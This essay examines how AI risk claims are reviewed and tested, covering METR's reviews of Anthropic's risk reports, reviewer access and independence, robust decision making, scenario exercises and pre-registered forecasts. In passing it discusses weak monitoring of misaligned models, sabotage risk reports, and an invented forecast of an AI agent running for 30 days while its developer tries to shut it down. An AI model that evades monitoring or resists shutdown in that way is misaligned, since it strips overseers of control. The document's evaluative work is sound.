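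In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

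The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. But that version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published one, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who scored the published report against the American intelligence standards could not have known this. Leaving out unfavourable examples can raise a document's score without making anything in it false.

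The doubt about methods matters because a clean test result is weaker evidence when the test is less likely to find a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. Finding nothing reduces that chance to about 5% if the tests would find such a problem half the time, but only to about 9% if they would find it one time in ten.

### Same conclusion, different reasons

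Even when the risk is low, the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is able to cause one, the model tries to, and the safeguards fail. Two analysts might both think the risk is low, one mainly because the model behaves well and the other mainly because its abilities are limited.

| | Analyst reassured by behaviour | Analyst reassured by limited abilities |
|---|---|---|
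| Model is capable of it | 20% | 2% |
| A capable model would try | 5% | 50% |
| Safeguards would fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk if a later model is 80% likely to be capable | 2% | 20% |

The analysts give the same estimate for today's model, but their estimates for a later one differ by a factor of ten. Someone who knew only that the company and the reviewer both called the risk low would miss their most important disagreement. METR's reasons for reassurance stop holding as models improve, which they are doing quickly.

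If one analyst puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 0.5%, a year without a catastrophe is unlikely to settle who was right, because it is almost as likely under either estimate. A true conclusion is also weak evidence that the argument for it was sound. Most AI models so far have not caused a catastrophe, so someone could have written "the risk is low" about each of them, given any argument for it, and probably been right. Reviewers who grade the argument separately from its conclusion provide information that the outcome will not.

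METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate. A staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied only on the original report, but later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

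In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the equivalent section of the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed. Companies attach precautions to such thresholds, so this kind of disagreement can have practical consequences even when both sides call the risk low.

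### Access

Reviewers' access to Anthropic has varied a lot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first such report, as practice for future obligations and published it with an internal review and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts and written answers and interviewed staff, and both the report and the review changed as a result. For a review of the Claude Opus 4.6 model in March 2026, METR (2026) saw passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got replies to more than two dozen questions. The October review of the misalignment section relied on a single document, while the November review of automated research used extensive non-public data.

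Reviewers with more access should catch more errors, but we can't tell how many more from these reviews, because they covered different claims and models. METR could measure the difference by having two groups review the same section, one with only the published text and one with full access. The October review suggests the difference could be large, since a few withheld examples were enough to change the reviewers' view of the monitoring.

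On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that not all safety information can be public, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company instead wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

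### The right to publish

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review. But readers never see a vetoed review, so they can't tell from the published ones whether a company would always allow criticism.

The new arrangement has better terms. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic cannot block the six METR staff from publishing their findings. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR can disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

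In practice the reader may see less. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The November assessment therefore had large gaps despite stronger rights than the October review, whose text was intact.

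This leaves readers trusting the reviewer's judgment, which Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers a serious problem at this stage. An accountant can audit a company in private because accountants agree on what to check. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so "verifying" a company's claims amounts to expert opinion that outsiders can't examine. Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards that way. Anthropic also has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could add to the risks under review. But that reason applies best to technical recipes, and is a much weaker reason for withholding examples of failed monitoring, unless they would help someone avoid the monitoring.

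### Independence

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks METR still falls well short of being a meaningful check on the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would usually have to withdraw over close personal relationships with the people they audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has granted METR.

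The last point is the hardest to answer. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic's chief executive has offered as a comparison, work for a regulator that banks can't dismiss. The evidence on social ties is more mixed. METR has repeatedly published that Anthropic's arguments don't support its conclusions, which reviewers who felt too close to the company to criticise it wouldn't usually do. Closeness may still make reviewers readier to fault an argument than to call a product dangerous. Every review described here accepted that the risk was low, but we would also expect that if the risk really was low.

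Shared beliefs may be a bigger problem than friendship. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) warn that reviewers can miss errors because they think too much alike or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. The field of AI risk is small. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the October review, was one of the two forecasters who supplied the inputs for the *AI 2027* timelines model. Someone with that background may well notice dangers that others overlook, but may also share assumptions with the people at Anthropic who worry about the same dangers. An expert who thinks the whole threat model is misconceived would look for different errors. Anthropic's report also contains a review by its own model, Claude, which is a useful experiment, but Claude is about the least independent reviewer Anthropic could have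 used.

### Whether authors must answer

A review is of limited use if the authors can ignore it. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered titotal's audit point by point and changed their write-up, but they didn't have to. Journals at least make authors reply to reviewers before publication, and a safety regulator can refuse a licence.

Anthropic has answered METR's questions during reviews and has revised its reports, but a revision does not always resolve the objection. After METR criticised the February report, Anthropic planned changes to the public version. METR's second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, anticipated those changes and still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

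The timing of a review affects how people respond to it. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which having to justify a judgment made people take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made them defensive and more committed to a failing course. An earlier literature review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps to explain the difference. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinions they don't know, whereas people already committed to a view tend to look for justifications. By the time a company sends a finished risk report to reviewers, its staff have usually committed themselves to the conclusions, and the model is often already in use.

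Anthropic could therefore name its reviewers before drafting begins, include one whose opinions its staff can't predict, and agree in advance to publish a reply to each main objection, either accepting it, rejecting it with reasons, or naming the evidence that would settle it. METR's finding about limited capabilities would be a good first test, because Anthropic would have to explain what it will rely on once its models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

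## Testing a strategy against several futures

Audits and reviews mostly examine the future that a document's authors expect. Whether a forecast is right depends on whether that future arrives, but a strategy can be a good choice even if a different future arrives, and a bad one even if the forecast was nearly right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread, and the preparations had not allowed for that.

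### Robust decision making

In the early 2000s researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems where people can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. Instead of looking for the best option in the likeliest future, analysts look for one that does acceptably well in many. Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes testing strategies in hundreds of futures, which takes a computer model, but three are enough to show the steps:

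1. List the options, and the futures that would call for different actions.
2. Estimate how well each option would do in each future.
3. Find the futures in which each option fails.
4. Revise the options to fix those failures, and test them again.

Suppose a government has money for one AI programme. Option A protects AI companies from theft and sets up emergency powers. Option B hires technical staff who can work on whatever problem comes up. Option C retrains workers who lose their jobs. The table gives invented scores for each option in each future, with the *regret* in brackets. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score any option gets in that future.

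| Option | Fast AI progress | Middle | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: security and emergency powers | 9 (0) | 2 (4) | 1 (3) | 4 |
| B: technical staff | 6 (3) | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 3 |
| C: retraining | 3 (6) | 6 (0) | 2 (2) | 6 |

B is the safest choice because the government could lose at most 3 points by choosing it. Reaching this conclusion didn't require estimating how likely each future was.

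The fourth step may be the most valuable, though it is easy to skip. B does worst in the fast future, so the government could hire the staff and have them draft emergency powers for use only if AI progress speeds up. Suppose this version scores 8, 5 and 3, losing a point in the slow future because the drafting wasted some staff time. Its regret is then only 1 in every future.

### When probabilities still matter

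Suppose the government thinks fast progress has a 70% chance, middle 20% and slow 10%. A's expected score is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.8. B's is 5.6 and C's is 3.5. Someone who trusts those probabilities should prefer A to B, and choosing B for safety would lower the expected score by 1.2 points.

The test still reduces how much anyone needs to know. A scores 3 points more than B in the fast future and 3 fewer in each of the others, so A is the better bet whenever fast progress is more than 50% likely, however the remaining probability is divided. It can still be hard to judge whether fast progress is that likely. If "fast" meant AGI before 2028, the forecasts of 35–65% that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave in November would fall on both sides of 50%. The revised version of B has an expected score of 6.9, slightly more than A's, so finding a better option can help more than settling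 the argument about probabilities.

Analysts who leave out probabilities can also bring them back by accident if they average the scores, because an average gives every listed future equal weight. On a simple average, B beats A by 5 to 4. If the analysts split the fast future into three versions, led by the United States, by China or by neither, and each version keeps the same scores, A wins by 6 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

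Adding an option can change the largest regret of the existing options, though splitting a future doesn't. Suppose we add option D, an all-out bet on fast progress that scores 14, 0 and 0. The largest regrets are then 5 for A, 8 for B and 6 for D, so A becomes the safest choice even though the scores of A and B haven't changed.

The scores are guesses. In the original table, if B scored 4 instead of 6 in the fast future, its largest regret would be 5, and A would be the safest. An analyst should vary the scores, as in an assumption audit, and distrust any winner that would lose if a score changed by a point or two.

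### Scenario scrutiny

Scoring an option requires some idea of what would happen if a government chose it. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo ask anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. Even a one-page story is better than none. Turner and Kokotajlo expect the exercise to expose six kinds of weakness.

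| Weakness | Example of a proposal | What the writer would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to values with no content | Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | What would that look like in practice? |
| Bad analogy | Retrain workers, as after earlier automation | What if AI can do the new jobs too? |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | What does the winner then do with its lead? |
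| People ignoring their own incentives | An international safety agreement | Who would gain by breaking it? |
| Inconsistency | A pause agreed before anyone can verify it | How would each side check on the other? |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI companies liable for harm | Would liability stop a company that distrusts its own AI but has a rival two months behind? |

The pause example comes from their own work. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for verifying a robust agreement didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed what they thought governments should do now. This is good evidence that writing a story can reveal a flaw, though they don't compare writing stories with other ways of finding flaws, such as asking a sceptical colleague.

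Turner and Kokotajlo compare a plausible story to the blueprint that a building firm has to submit with its bid, and they don't claim that such a story is enough to justify a policy. They warn that writers may become too attached to one detailed future and recommend writing several with different starting conditions.

That advice matters because whoever proposes a policy usually chooses the story. Options A and C in the invented table would each pass if tested only on a favorable story, since each is the best choice in some future. For modest proposals, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest a stricter check, in which the writer starts from the future they expect and asks how much they would have to change it before the policy made a difference.

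A reader of the post objected that governments often act on impulse or pride instead of in their own interests. Turner and Kokotajlo allow for that, but want the writer to state the reason.

### One country behaves well

The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, went through this kind of test, but only some of the actors in it had to behave realistically. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else acts naturally, including by trying to thwart America when that is in their interest.

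The planners test the deal against a fairly severe case, in which China cheats as much as it can and hides about 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors. They calculate that China would need more than a decade with those chips to build an AI that could give it a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, which is one reason the plan doesn't simply stop AI development.

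An adviser to the American government can reasonably assume that the government takes the advice. But a deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and a president who hadn't signed it might not want it. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, as a warning that such deals fall apart. That agreement collapsed after a new American president withdrew from it, and the story rules out that kind of event.

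Kokotajlo wants people to use the plan in *AI 2040* as a minimum standard and ask whether each alternative leads to an outcome at least as good. The comparison is useful if critics judge both proposals under the same assumptions. If they imagine ordinary politicians carrying out the rival policy and wise ones carrying out *AI 2040*, *AI 2040* will usually look better.

Readers also had trouble telling the plan's aims from its predictions. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, made this complaint, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A supplement marks which parts of the plan are hopes and which are meant to be realistic. Anyone testing the plan needs that list, because the plan has failed if an aim is not achieved but may still work if a prediction is wrong.

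### Threat models and theories of victory

A tester also needs to know what counts as success. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the AI strategy research group Convergence Analysis, suggests judging strategies against both threat models and *theories of victory*. It uses "threat models" more narrowly, to mean paths to an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Theories of victory are paths to avoiding one. The tester asks which step in a threat model the strategy would block, and which step in a theory of victory it would help bring about.

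Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. It suggests that a good theory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable, meaning that the risk should keep falling instead of settling at a low level. A constant 1% risk of catastrophe per year gives about a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the total chance would never exceed about 18%.

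A strategy built around one theory of victory is a bet on one future, just like a strategy built around one forecast. Some theories, for example, work only if making AI safe turns out to be technically easy. So the tester should ask whether the strategy would also help if its theory failed. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that *AI 2040* would work as written. Soares thinks attempting it might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down advanced AI development, which is a different theory of victory. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who supports the plan, says its core of verification and transparency would be worth having even if governments carried out the rest badly.

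Testing a strategy against many futures quickly becomes unwieldy. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which five variables produce 486 possible futures. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each variable separately, which can miss how the variables combine. For example, slow AI progress may be better if making AI safe is hard, but fast progress may be better if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables with more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios by surveying experts and using a computer. Four scenarios are few enough to test, but a strategy that does well in all of them is robust only if the experts' forecasts are accurate, and people usually test several futures because they doubt forecasts.

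### Published stress tests

GO-Science left action by the UK government out of its five AI scenarios so that departments could add a policy to each one and see what difference it would make. CFG did something similar for Europe in *AI Preparedness* (2026). Seven staff members separately rated more than 40 policy options for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how each would perform in CFG's five futures. The team kept 20. It flagged options if at least three raters saw serious disadvantages in particular futures, which is a sensible way to preserve disagreement that an average would hide.

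The published assessments mostly describe how useful an option would be. Technology for verifying AI treaties, for example, is rated "essential" in "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy", and less urgent in "Plateau". But almost any competent policy is somewhat useful in every future. To calculate regret, the raters would have needed to ask what else the same money could do.

CFG also recommends its policies as a package and warns governments not to pick out single ones, because missing parts undermine the whole. But its raters judged the policies individually, and its method did not capture how the policies depend on one another. CFG rates the political feasibility of one policy, a unified European capital market, as low, so the realistic case to test is an incomplete package.

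Mengesha and colleagues tried a more systematic version for AI emergencies involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. They built 28 scenarios by combining yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid choosing only futures that came easily to mind. They rated government capabilities against each scenario, then ranked the capabilities under five rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without backfiring, and another counts only those in which it is decisive.

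Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could therefore act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But any capability that is at least moderately effective qualifies under four of the five rules, so some of the agreement results from how the rules were designed. Under the rule that required decisive effects, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%. The team had rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the ranking as tentative.

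### Tabletop exercises

In a *tabletop exercise*, people play governments, companies or other groups and respond to an unfolding crisis. Turner and Kokotajlo value their exercise because each player pursues their role's interests, so nobody cooperates just because a scenario's author needs them to.

Such exercises and related workshops have become common. In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop at which 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations mapped two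 very different futures, then looked for actions that would be worth taking in 2026 in either case.

The same month, members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) described worst-case planning inside the AI industry. Japan's finance minister said the G7 countries intended to hold exercises on AI risks, but officials had not set a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*).

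The Canadian exercise led to recommendations, which are not the same as a changed policy. The best-documented change to a strategy from any of these tests is still the verification programme that Turner and Kokotajlo added to their plan as a result of writing a story. Organisers could measure the effect of an exercise by recording the participants' strategy beforehand and asking someone who wasn't there to compare it with their strategy six months later.

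A single exercise can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. If a strategy would collapse in one of every five realistic plays, one exercise would have an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten independent exercises would have an 89% chance of revealing it at least once.

### Plans that pass by being vague

Suppose the government in the invented example adds a fourth option, "take appropriate measures on AI". A rater pictures emergency powers in the fast future and gives the plan 9, retraining in the middle future and gives it 6, and technical staff in the slow future and gives it 4. On these scores, the vague plan has no regret in any future and beats every real option. But the government could not get all three scores, because it has to spend the money before it knows which future it is in.

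Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested the publicly available policies of five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, for 75 cases in all. The scenarios came in sets of three, and in each set the AI acted more independently from one scenario to the next. In one set, an AI helps a student with a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules before scoring. To pass, a university's documents had to name someone with the power to decide, and give criteria, a procedure and a way to have the decision reviewed.

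The universities' documents gave no complete answer in 55 of the 75 cases. They gave one in 16 of the 25 cases where the AI only assisted, 4 of the 25 where it acted for someone, and none of the 25 where it acted independently. In 50 cases the documents named a responsible role but said too little about how that person should decide. No case involved directly contradictory documents, but this is limited reassurance because vague policies rarely contradict each other.

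Poudyal wrote the scenarios and scored every case alone, and staff may well improvise good answers that no document contains, so the results are weak evidence about how well the universities would cope. The scoring rule is still worth copying. Under that rule, the government in the example would have to say who will do what with the money before anyone scores the plan. "Appropriate measures" would then mean A, B, C or another specific option, and would get that option's scores in all three futures.

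## Stating in advance what would count as being wrong

Vague forecasts, like vague plans, can pass scrutiny because readers decide afterwards what the author meant. Authors can prevent this by *pre-registration*, which means publishing a dated record of what they predict and how others should judge it before the evidence arrives. Scientists already pre-register experiments, and people who write scenarios and threat models can do much the same.

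### Rewriting a vague claim

Here is an invented claim from a threat model: "AI agents could soon escape their developers' control, with serious consequences." Nothing that happens could show that it was wrong. It has no date or probability, and an agent that sends one unwanted email has arguably escaped control. The author could pre-register this version instead:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dated claim | By 31 December 2029, an AI agent will have run for 30 days in a row on outside computers while its developer was trying to shut it down |
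| Probability | 10% |
| Resolution rules | "Yes" if the developer or a national government publicly confirms it by 30 June 2030, otherwise "no". Tests that the computers' owners agreed to don't count |
| Signpost A | By the end of 2027, a government institute reports a test in which an agent kept a copy of itself running for a week while staff tried to stop it |
| Signpost B | By the end of 2027, at least three of the five largest cloud companies verify every customer who rents more than 1,000 chips |
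| Change of view | A new probability for each combination of results |
| Frozen copy | A dated copy on a site that the author can't edit, with any revisions added below it |

*Signposts* are observable events, named in advance, that would make one future more or less likely. Other people can score the new version of the claim, but it wrongly counts an agent that escapes unnoticed as a "no".

### How far each signpost should move the estimate

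Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. The author multiplies the odds of the claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the author thinks signpost A has an 80% chance of happening if the claim will come true, and a 40% chance if it won't. If A happens, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If A doesn't happen, the author multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, which gives 1 to 27, or about 4%.

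Identity checks would make escape harder, so signpost B points the other way. Suppose it has a 30% chance if the claim will come true and a 60% chance if it won't. If B happens, the estimate falls to about 5%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 16%. The author can then publish the estimate for every combination:

| | B happens | B doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 10% | 28% |
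| A doesn't happen | 2% | 6% |

The updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the starting probability. Here A has a 44% chance of happening, and 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% gives the original 10%. An author who would become more worried if the test succeeded, but no less worried if it failed, has made a mistake, and writing down both updated probabilities exposes it.

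### Choosing signposts

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely in one future than in another. CFG's "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" scenarios have the same figures for the automation of AI research until 2027, so seeing those figures come true would not help tell the two scenarios apart (the likelihood ratio is 1).

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose choosing signposts in clusters. They think scenario planning gives too broad a view to act on and forecasting gives too narrow a view, so they want to combine the two. Each question has to pass the *clairvoyance test*, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" doesn't.

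Precise questions also protect analysts from their own misjudgments. People who have imagined a scenario more readily see signs of it, and analysts are often poor at telling which current events will matter. Scoblic and Tetlock add that questions that could disprove a hypothesis are often the most informative. Forecasts on precise questions can also change before the events happen, which gives earlier warning.

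The questions in a cluster should bear on the long-run outcome but not on one another. Suppose the agent claim had a third signpost, a similar test at a second institute that would always give the same result as the first. If both tests succeeded, counting them separately would multiply the odds by four and raise the estimate to 31%, when the evidence supports only 18%. Signposts A and B make a better pair because one concerns what agents can do and the other concerns what cloud companies do about it.

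Scoblic and Tetlock's own example is less convincing. To detect whether a "Triumphant China", one of RAND's four scenarios for 2050, is emerging, they suggest asking whether China will control a disputed island at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network will overtake Voice of America in Africa. These questions are suitably varied, but growth above 10% was unlikely even for a triumphant China. If the chance were 5% in that future and 1% in the others, a "no" would multiply the odds of a triumphant China by only 0.96.

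Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a simplified version at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, broke them into near-term trends and asked a crowd to forecast 11 measures of those trends. They then measured how far each forecast was from a projection of past data and divided that distance by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected trade between the United States and China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9.

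Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising US–China tensions were the likeliest. But the largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which counted towards the third scenario, in which tensions fall. Averaging the trends in each scenario would have put the third one first. Remote work was presumably rising because of the pandemic, which would have happened in all three scenarios. Page and colleagues avoided this error because they didn't average across whole scenarios, which they thought would magnify mistakes in choosing and weighting the measures. A likelihood ratio for each measure would have addressed the problem more directly.

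### Conditional trees

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has gone furthest in measuring how informative signposts are. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for plausible earlier events that would change that estimate a lot. The resulting diagram, called a *conditional tree*, branches at each event and shows the updated risk at the end of each branch.

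Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules. The question on "administrative disempowerment", for example, resolves "yes" if AI systems in any country cross one of several thresholds by 2030, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

McCaslin and colleagues measure a question's *value of information* by how far its answer should change a person's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. They report it as a percentage of the maximum possible. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

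H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the percentage is the share of H that the answer is expected to remove. For the invented agent claim, signpost A would remove about 9% of the uncertainty and signpost B about 5%. Real signposts for extinction mostly did much worse. The table shows average results for four questions, with the factor by which a "yes" would multiply each group's estimate of the risk.

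| Question | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Risk multiplied by | Experts: uncertainty removed | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems restrict many people's votes, money or movement by 2030 | 3.6% | 13.4 | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.6% | 2.4 | 3.0% | 1.4 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.4% | 1.9 | 0.2% | 0.8 |
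| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 0.8 | 14.7% | 1.5 |

The superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% on average, and the experts, who were mostly worried about AI, put it at about 17%. On average, news that extinction-level pathogens were feasible would have raised the superforecasters' estimate and lowered the experts'. So a threat model's author can't register one update for everyone, and each reader needs to register their own.

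*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the same institute, describes a similar split. Sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without certain abilities appearing.

McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. For questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later questions, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions were fairly easy to beat, since they included whether a language model could win at chess, and the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions.

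These results rest on seven or eight superforecasters, and some rest on just one. That person gave AI a 0.5% chance of restricting people's lives on the stated scale by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. This answer scored 25%, while the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. Replacing it with their average would cut the ninefold advantage to about sixfold. Half of that person's estimated extinction risk comes from cases where the event happens, so if it hasn't happened by 2030, their estimate should fall to about 0.05%.

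It is also unclear whether people will update as they said they would. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the questions had resolved. Once the first questions resolve, the institute plans to check whether people updated as they had said. In August 2024 it posted several of the best questions on a public platform (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024), so a dated record now exists.

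*All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies a further limit. People who disagree often use different concepts to describe the world, so a question that one side considers decisive may look badly framed to the other.

### Forecasting questions in intelligence work

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American intelligence agencies struggled between 2010 and 2020 to bring crowd forecasts systematically into their analysis, even though the agencies seem to be natural users of such questions.

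Stebbins and colleagues at RAND therefore present forecasting as a supplement to established techniques such as scenario planning. They argue that probabilistic reasoning and carefully structured questions fit the principles in the intelligence directives. In a key assumptions check, for example, an analyst could turn the shakiest assumption into a question with a resolution date and ask several colleagues for probabilities. Adding forecasting to existing techniques is probably the easiest way to get analysts to use it, but they could also easily drop it when a deadline is close.

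*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a more detailed method developed jointly by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team starts with a policy issue and a set of scenarios, breaks the scenarios into driving forces and observable signals, and turns the signals into forecasting questions. It keeps the questions with the highest value of information, tracks the forecasts, and briefs policymakers in time for their planning cycle. If a question resolves in a way that contradicts an assumption, the team reconsiders the scenarios.

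The programme that did this work has since closed. According to RAND, its public platform and the two that preceded it collected 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, 298 of which were scored. The scores are now in a read-only archive. Most AI scenarios need someone to keep the record and resolve the questions for a decade or more, so an author should choose a host likely to last that long.

### What pre-registration has done in science

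The strictest form of this in science is the *registered report*. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it. In an ordinary pre-registration, researchers file a plan in a public registry without needing anyone's approval. The plan often includes a *pre-analysis plan*, which specifies the statistical analysis.

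The clearest sign that these practices have an effect is the share of studies that report the result the researchers hoped for. *Preregistration in practice* collects three comparisons from psychology. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* adds one from brain research, which counts a study as "positive" if it has at least one significant effect.

| Comparison | Pre-registered studies with positive results | Other studies with positive results |
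|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 81% | 97% |

Registered reports make the biggest difference, probably because they stop researchers from changing the hypothesis to fit the data and stop journals from rejecting a paper for finding no effect. Publication bias is a serious problem. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study in which 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

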